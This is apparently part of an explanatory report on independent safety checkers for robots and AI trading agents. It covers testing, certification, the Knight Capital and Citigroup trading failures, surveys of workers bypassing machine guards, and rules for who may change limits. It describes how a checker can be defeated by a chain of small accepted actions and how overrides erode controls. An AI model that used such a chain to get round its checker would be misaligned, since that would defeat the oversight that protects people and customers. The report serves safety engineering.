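1. Replay recorded actions. Give the checker the data it would have had at the time, with the original delays and errors. Add known accidents and invented unsafe actions, and write down the correct verdicts beforehand. Repeat the whole set after every change. A replay can't show what would have happened after a refusal, because the recording continues as if the action had gone ahead.

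2. Inject faults. Freeze a camera image, send a price of zero, shift a clock, or crash the checker halfway through an action. Each time, confirm that no command gets through without a verdict, and measure how long the robot or account takes to reach its safe state. Also send a harmless test command along every route that should be closed.

3. Run the checker without the power to block. It examines live actions and logs its verdicts, while the existing safeguards stay in charge. Rashie plans such a "shadow mode" as a first phase, in which people's compliance reviews serve as the comparison. Reviewers should examine a random sample of passed actions as well as the refusals, or they won't find the misses. If they find no mistake in 300 passed actions, the same $3/n$ rule puts the share of wrong passes below 1%.

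4. Let the checker block actions, but under strict limits at first. An arm might start at a tenth of its normal speed behind a fence, and a trading agent with orders of up to $100. Decide in advance what has to happen before each increase, and go back a stage after any failure that nobody can explain. Test the fallback again at each stage, because a faster arm needs more room to stop.

5. Search for sequences of small actions that add up to a forbidden one. A robot might push a knife 1 cm at a time toward the edge of a counter. If the checker limits only the length of each push, it will accept every one until the knife falls. Define the forbidden result, such as a knife within 10 cm of the edge, and let a program look for accepted actions that lead to it in a simulator.

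An exhaustive search works only for short sequences. With five possible actions at each step, checking all sequences of up to ten actions takes about 12 million checks, or ten minutes at 50 microseconds each. For sequences of up to 20 actions, it would take almost 190 years. Searches for longer sequences therefore have to concentrate on promising ones, as the program that found profitable split orders in the TradeGauntlet study did, and they can miss some harmful sequences. If a search finds a harmful sequence, the builder should limit the total effect, for example the knife's distance from the edge, because a rule against that one sequence would still allow similar ones.

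### Certification in 2026

ASTM's aviation standard F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), treats run-time assurance as an alternative to verifying a complex function before flight. It lets an aircraft maker combine a checker with software that ASTM describes as not developed to traditional aerospace standards. The checker and its fallback must meet the level of assurance set by a safety assessment, according to AI Standards Hub's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Most of the burden of proof therefore moves from the proposer to the checker.

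Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, whose team included staff of Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration, explained the reasoning during the revision. The standard's title then mentioned only unmanned aircraft, but the published edition covers aircraft in general. ASTM still lists the 2021 edition as active.

For other machines, ISO and IEC published a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. It discusses both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, which is the usual arrangement for a robot with a separate checker. A technical report contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. ISO and IEC have been working on a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that is meant to include requirements.

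The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Under it, software counts as a safety component if a company sells it separately to perform a safety function and the machine could work without it. A checker for robot arms could fit this description.

Manufacturers can assess many products themselves, but six categories require an outside assessor. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, one category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and another is machines with such systems built in. The regulation reserves outside assessment for serious risks where, for example, standards are missing or methods of risk assessment are uncertain.

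This group clearly includes a checker that keeps learning during use and excludes one with fixed speed and distance limits. The wording is less clear about a learned model whose developer stops training it before delivery. The rule gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned models out of the safety function and use a simple checker with fixed rules to protect people.

Until 27 July 2026, a machine with AI in a safety function could have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. Since then, the Machinery Regulation has been the main framework, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation. The European Commission must add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires them to apply by 2 August 2028.

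For the 18 months before that date, outside assessors may have to judge learned safety components without these detailed requirements. Manufacturers may rely on harmonised standards under the AI Act in the meantime, and the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply in full. EUROGIP reported that no harmonised AI standards existed under the Machinery Regulation as of August 2026.

The July change also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. The text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, quality control or better performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the label by calling a model a productivity feature if its errors could injure someone.

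Order checkers have no comparable certificate. Under Rule 15c3-5, US brokers review their own controls, and the chief executive certifies each year that the controls comply. The rule has no procedure for approving a product in advance, so a broker that adopted Rashie's design would itself have to show that the design meets the rule.

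## Managing overrides, changed limits and bypassed checks

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. In March 2012 its chief executive signed the yearly certificate, believing that the firm's controls complied with Rule 15c3-5. Five months later, an incomplete software update made Knight trade unwanted shares for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

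### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The fault lay in SMARS, the router that split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to Power Peg, a function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg counted the shares that had traded and stopped once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

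In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange retail-order program and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the work.

On 1 August the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had its counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already full. Knight made 4 million trades in 397 million shares from 212 small retail orders, or about 1.9 million shares per order. It ended up with a long position of $3.5 billion in some stocks and a short position of $3.15 billion in others.

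Knight had checks at several points before SMARS, but the error arose after the last of them. The SEC found no adequate control immediately before the market, such as a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it:

$$\text{shares traded} + \text{shares in open child orders} \leq \text{shares in the parent order}$$

A checker that ran outside SMARS, Knight's order router, and kept its own count could have refused the first excess child order. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were filled, but it didn't send this information to SMARS.

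Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. If the unwanted positions grew evenly to their final $6.65 billion, they passed $2 million in less than a second. Staff watched the positions on a tool that gave no alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight also missed an early warning. Between 8:01 and 9:30, when the market opened, its system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

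Knight had no rule on when to disconnect SMARS, so it kept trading after the opening while the technicians looked for the fault. They then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers as well. The loss averaged about $10 million per minute, so disconnecting SMARS before looking for the fault would have been worthwhile even at a high risk of a false alarm.

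Knight had an earlier, smaller accident in October 2011, when a trading desk kept quoting prices from test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added a checklist item, but didn't examine whether its other systems could send wrong orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

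### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London-based broker had far more checks, but its traders could dismiss most of the warnings with one click. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader there wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

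The trader checked the basket's value in a field that depended on an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the software used −1 as the index price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million, so did not notice the mistake and continued. The software should have stopped the order when the price was missing.

A window then opened with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible at a time. Without scrolling, the trader could cancel the whole basket or override all the soft blocks at once. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that the warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and showed no total because price data were missing. A final window showed the remaining value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

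| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejected on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading system suspended while they were trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

By then, 14 minutes after the orders went out, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. The total was limited partly because the trading algorithm was spreading the sales over the whole day. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

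The hard blocks missed so much because they applied to each stock separately. The limit was $2 billion per stock, and the average order in the basket was for $1.3 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on a basket's total value since 2013, but nobody had extended it to Europe. The FCA concluded that this block would have cancelled the whole basket. A hard limit based on each stock's daily trading volume would have done the same, but Citigroup applied that limit only to orders that didn't go through its algorithms.

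Citigroup had also loosened another limit, the price move at which its system suspended an order, from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing. Nobody reviewed the new limit for over two years, by which time the reason for it no longer held. On the day of the accident this control suspended only eight orders, and Citigroup restored the 5% limit four days later.

The people who monitored trading didn't stop the sale either. One desk, which was covering for colleagues on leave, received 284 alerts about oversized orders and didn't pass them on. Its staff were busy phoning people to find out why the market was falling. A second team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had noticed the error and cancelled the orders.

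Within two weeks, Citigroup added a $4 billion basket limit and cut the limit per stock to $250 million. The new basket limit alone would allow an order 69 times as large as the one the trader intended, so catching smaller mistakes depends on other limits or on warnings that people read.

The Prudential Regulation Authority also lists earlier warning signs. Audits in 2020 found that managers of one business didn't monitor how traders overrode soft blocks. In another business, traders changed a limit on automated quotes about 985 times in 14 months without approval, which they didn't know they needed. Only 31 of those changes raised the limit, but nobody could examine them.

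In January 2021 Citigroup switched off a check in its order router because another system already performed it. A software bug also disabled the router's check for duplicate orders. That May, the router generated over a million orders for a single stock, at about 600 per second. The monitoring staff received no alert because the disabled checks couldn't raise one.

### How often people bypass machine guards

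Knight and Citigroup lost their protection by mistake, whereas people in factories often disable a guard on purpose. For *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues questioned almost a thousand safety experts in Germany and studied about 200 machines in detail. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) gives their main result, which is that people had bypassed around 37% of protective devices, temporarily or permanently, on both new and old machines.

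DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022 with 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, respondents estimated that 27.2% of machines had a bypassed guard, 17.2% only for a certain task and 10% permanently. Permanent bypasses are more dangerous because they also endanger people who don't know about them.

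The drop from 37% to 27% doesn't prove an improvement. The older figure is for protective devices in metalworking, while the newer one is for machines in all industries. For wood and metal companies, the new survey's estimate is 39.6%. Both surveys also relied largely on estimates. DGUV recruited respondents through trade fairs, safety journals and social media, which may have attracted people already worried about the problem.

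The reasons people bypass guards are clearer than how often they do it. When asked which tasks most often lead to bypassing, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting, 52.1% setup and 51.1% repair. In all of these, someone has to see the machine move from close by, but opening the guard stops it. If the maker hasn't provided a safe way to do this, the worker has to bypass the guard or leave the job undone. HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* found a similar pattern on computer-controlled machine tools, where people commonly defeated interlocks during setting up, proving, and removing metal chips and burrs.

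People also bypass safeguards less often when they get in the way less. In the DGUV survey, 45.4% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently bypass movable guards such as doors, compared with 14.9% for devices such as light barriers.

Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of the bypass. In companies where superiors tolerated bypassing, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had a bypassed guard, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. There, 36.8% of respondents reported an accident caused by a bypassed guard, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. Tolerance may well encourage bypassing, but part of the link could exist because an accident reveals what superiors knew. Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, calls superiors the best protection until every workplace has guards that are convenient and hard to defeat.

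A checker should offer a restricted mode for tasks that are hard to do under its normal checks, so that nobody needs to turn the checks off. For example, a technician who has to watch a gripper up close could move the arm very slowly, and only while holding down an enabling button. A developer debugging a trading agent could use a practice account, or a real one with a limit of $10 per order.

### Faults that FINRA's examiners keep finding

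Trading firms weaken their checks in less visible ways. FINRA's 2017 *Market Access Controls* reports that some firms used soft blocks or post-trade checks for bond orders where the rule required hard blocks. One firm's system let a customer place one more order over the credit limit before the block took effect. Other firms raised limits for busy days, such as when a stock index was rebalanced, and never lowered them again.

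Some limits had no recorded reason. One firm gave traders at an affiliate hundreds of millions of dollars each in buying power, and several billion together, with no data to support the figures. Another firm's check allowed orders of up to five times a stock's average daily volume.

The lists for 2024 and 2026 contain much the same faults. In both years, FINRA criticized firms that couldn't document why their limits were reasonable, had no procedure for returning temporary limits to their old values, or left certain order types out of their price checks. The 2026 list adds firms that rely on several separate control systems without looking at the total, for example when a customer sends messages through different connections. FINRA doesn't state how many firms had each fault, so we can't tell from the lists whether the problems are becoming more common. But they have persisted for nine years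 despite regular warnings to the industry, which suggests that written reminders aren't enough. The checker itself has to enforce as many of the operating rules as possible.

### Who may change a limit

Tightening a limit and loosening one should require different permissions, because tightening a limit by mistake usually loses some business, while loosening one by mistake can cause much larger losses.

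| Change | Who decides | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the system or tighten a limit | Anyone on duty | Takes effect at once; a second person reviews it afterwards |
| Loosen a limit for a while | One person asks, another approves | Written reason and an expiry time |
| Loosen a limit permanently | The same, plus the owner of the risk | Replay of past orders or motions under the new limit |
| Switch off or replace a check | The same as for a software release | Test of every remaining check |
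| Restart after a stop | Two people | Both have seen the broker's records or the robot cell |

Whoever approves a higher limit should not profit from it, and should see the old limit, the new limit and the largest loss the new one allows. An AI agent may request a higher limit but must not be able to approve it. A second agent built on the same model doesn't count as the approver either.

A private customer has no colleague to ask, but a delay can provide some of the same protection. If a higher limit takes effect only the next morning, the customer has a night to reconsider, and an attacker with access to the account also has to wait.

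Temporary limits should end without anyone having to remember them. The checker can look up the limit afresh for each order:

```
current_limit(account):
    t = temporary_limit(account)
    if t exists
       and t.approved_by != t.requested_by
       and now() < t.expires:
        return t.value
    return normal_limit(account)
```

Suppose a firm raises an account's limit from 10,000 to 15,000 shares until the market closes, and the account still holds 13,000 at the close. The old limit then applies again, and the checker accepts only orders that reduce the holding. The firm doesn't have to sell the extra 3,000 shares immediately, but if it wants to keep them, someone has to request an extension and give a reason.

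Permanent changes to limits also need a review date. If a review had been due three months after March 2020, someone at Citigroup would have had to justify the 15% figure or lower it.

Software updates can change a check without changing any limit. Before a server goes live, the firm should compare the digest of its program with that of the approved version, which would have exposed Knight's eighth server. After each update, and once a day, the firm should send a test order that each check must refuse. The test should cover the whole path up to a simulated exchange, because regulators found that Citigroup had tested its systems only individually. With a daily test, the duplicate check would have been lost for at most a day instead of about four months.

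### Reviewing refusals and overrides

Nobody should be able to override a hard block, only to change its limit through the procedure above. A soft block should be designed so that people have to read it. Instead of showing 711 lines, Citigroup's software could have shown the basket's total first and asked the trader to type it in. If the total is unknown, the soft block should become a hard one. FINRA recommends that firms have written steps for handling orders stopped by a soft block, record the reason for each release, and have a supervisor separately review those reasons.

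The checker should log every refusal, override and limit change, along with the proposed action, the data it used to decide, who intervened and why. Neither the proposer nor the people who use the override should be able to edit the log.

Its most useful number is often the share of soft blocks that people override. If traders override 396 of 400 warnings in a month, the warnings aren't working as a control, and a reviewer has to look at the 396 orders to find out why. If none was a mistake, the $3/n$ rule from the previous section puts the share of bad overrides below 1%, and the firm can raise the threshold. If several were mistakes, the threshold is in the right place and the firm should require a second person's approval.

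False refusals need the same attention, because each one gives users a reason to work around the checker. Suppose a warehouse arm stops wrongly 30 times per shift and, according to the log, 24 of those stops happen beside the same shiny shelf. Moving or covering the shelf would remove 80% of the false refusals without loosening any limit. Workers should be able to report a wrong stop with one button, and someone should tell them what came of the report.

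The log can also show that people are already bypassing a check. Refusals may drop to almost zero while the robot is as busy as before, or the hours in maintenance mode may rise. If workers cleared five jams inside a robot cell but the safety controller never registered the door opening, someone should inspect the door switch before the next shift.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Knight and Citigroup owned the trading software, the checks and the account, so they bore their own trading losses. When a private customer trades through an AI agent, one company supplies the model and another runs the broker's gateway, but the customer bears the loss under the terms of all five platforms that Finder compared. The companies that could improve the model or the checks therefore have little money at stake when an agent buys the wrong stock.

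Regulators' penalties don't close this gap. The SEC penalized Knight for inadequate controls, but a broker can comply fully with Rule 15c3-5 even if an agent loses a customer's own cash.

The June 2026 letter from seven House Democrats to the SEC about AI agents at retail brokers doesn't bind the SEC or give customers new rights. FINRA's position that firms remain responsible for supervising AI agents is a better fit for agents that brokers provide than for agents that customers connect from outside. FINRA doesn't mention AI agents in its 2026 findings on market access, so those findings give brokers no separate standard for checking an agent's orders.

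Customers can strengthen a future claim against the broker by setting their limits on the broker's server and keeping copies of the settings, their instructions to the agent and its replies. If the server accepts an order above a $500 cap that it was supposed to enforce, the customer can point to a failure in the broker's own system, although the terms may still restrict any compensation. A customer who set the limit only in the agent's prompt would have to argue about how the model interpreted it.
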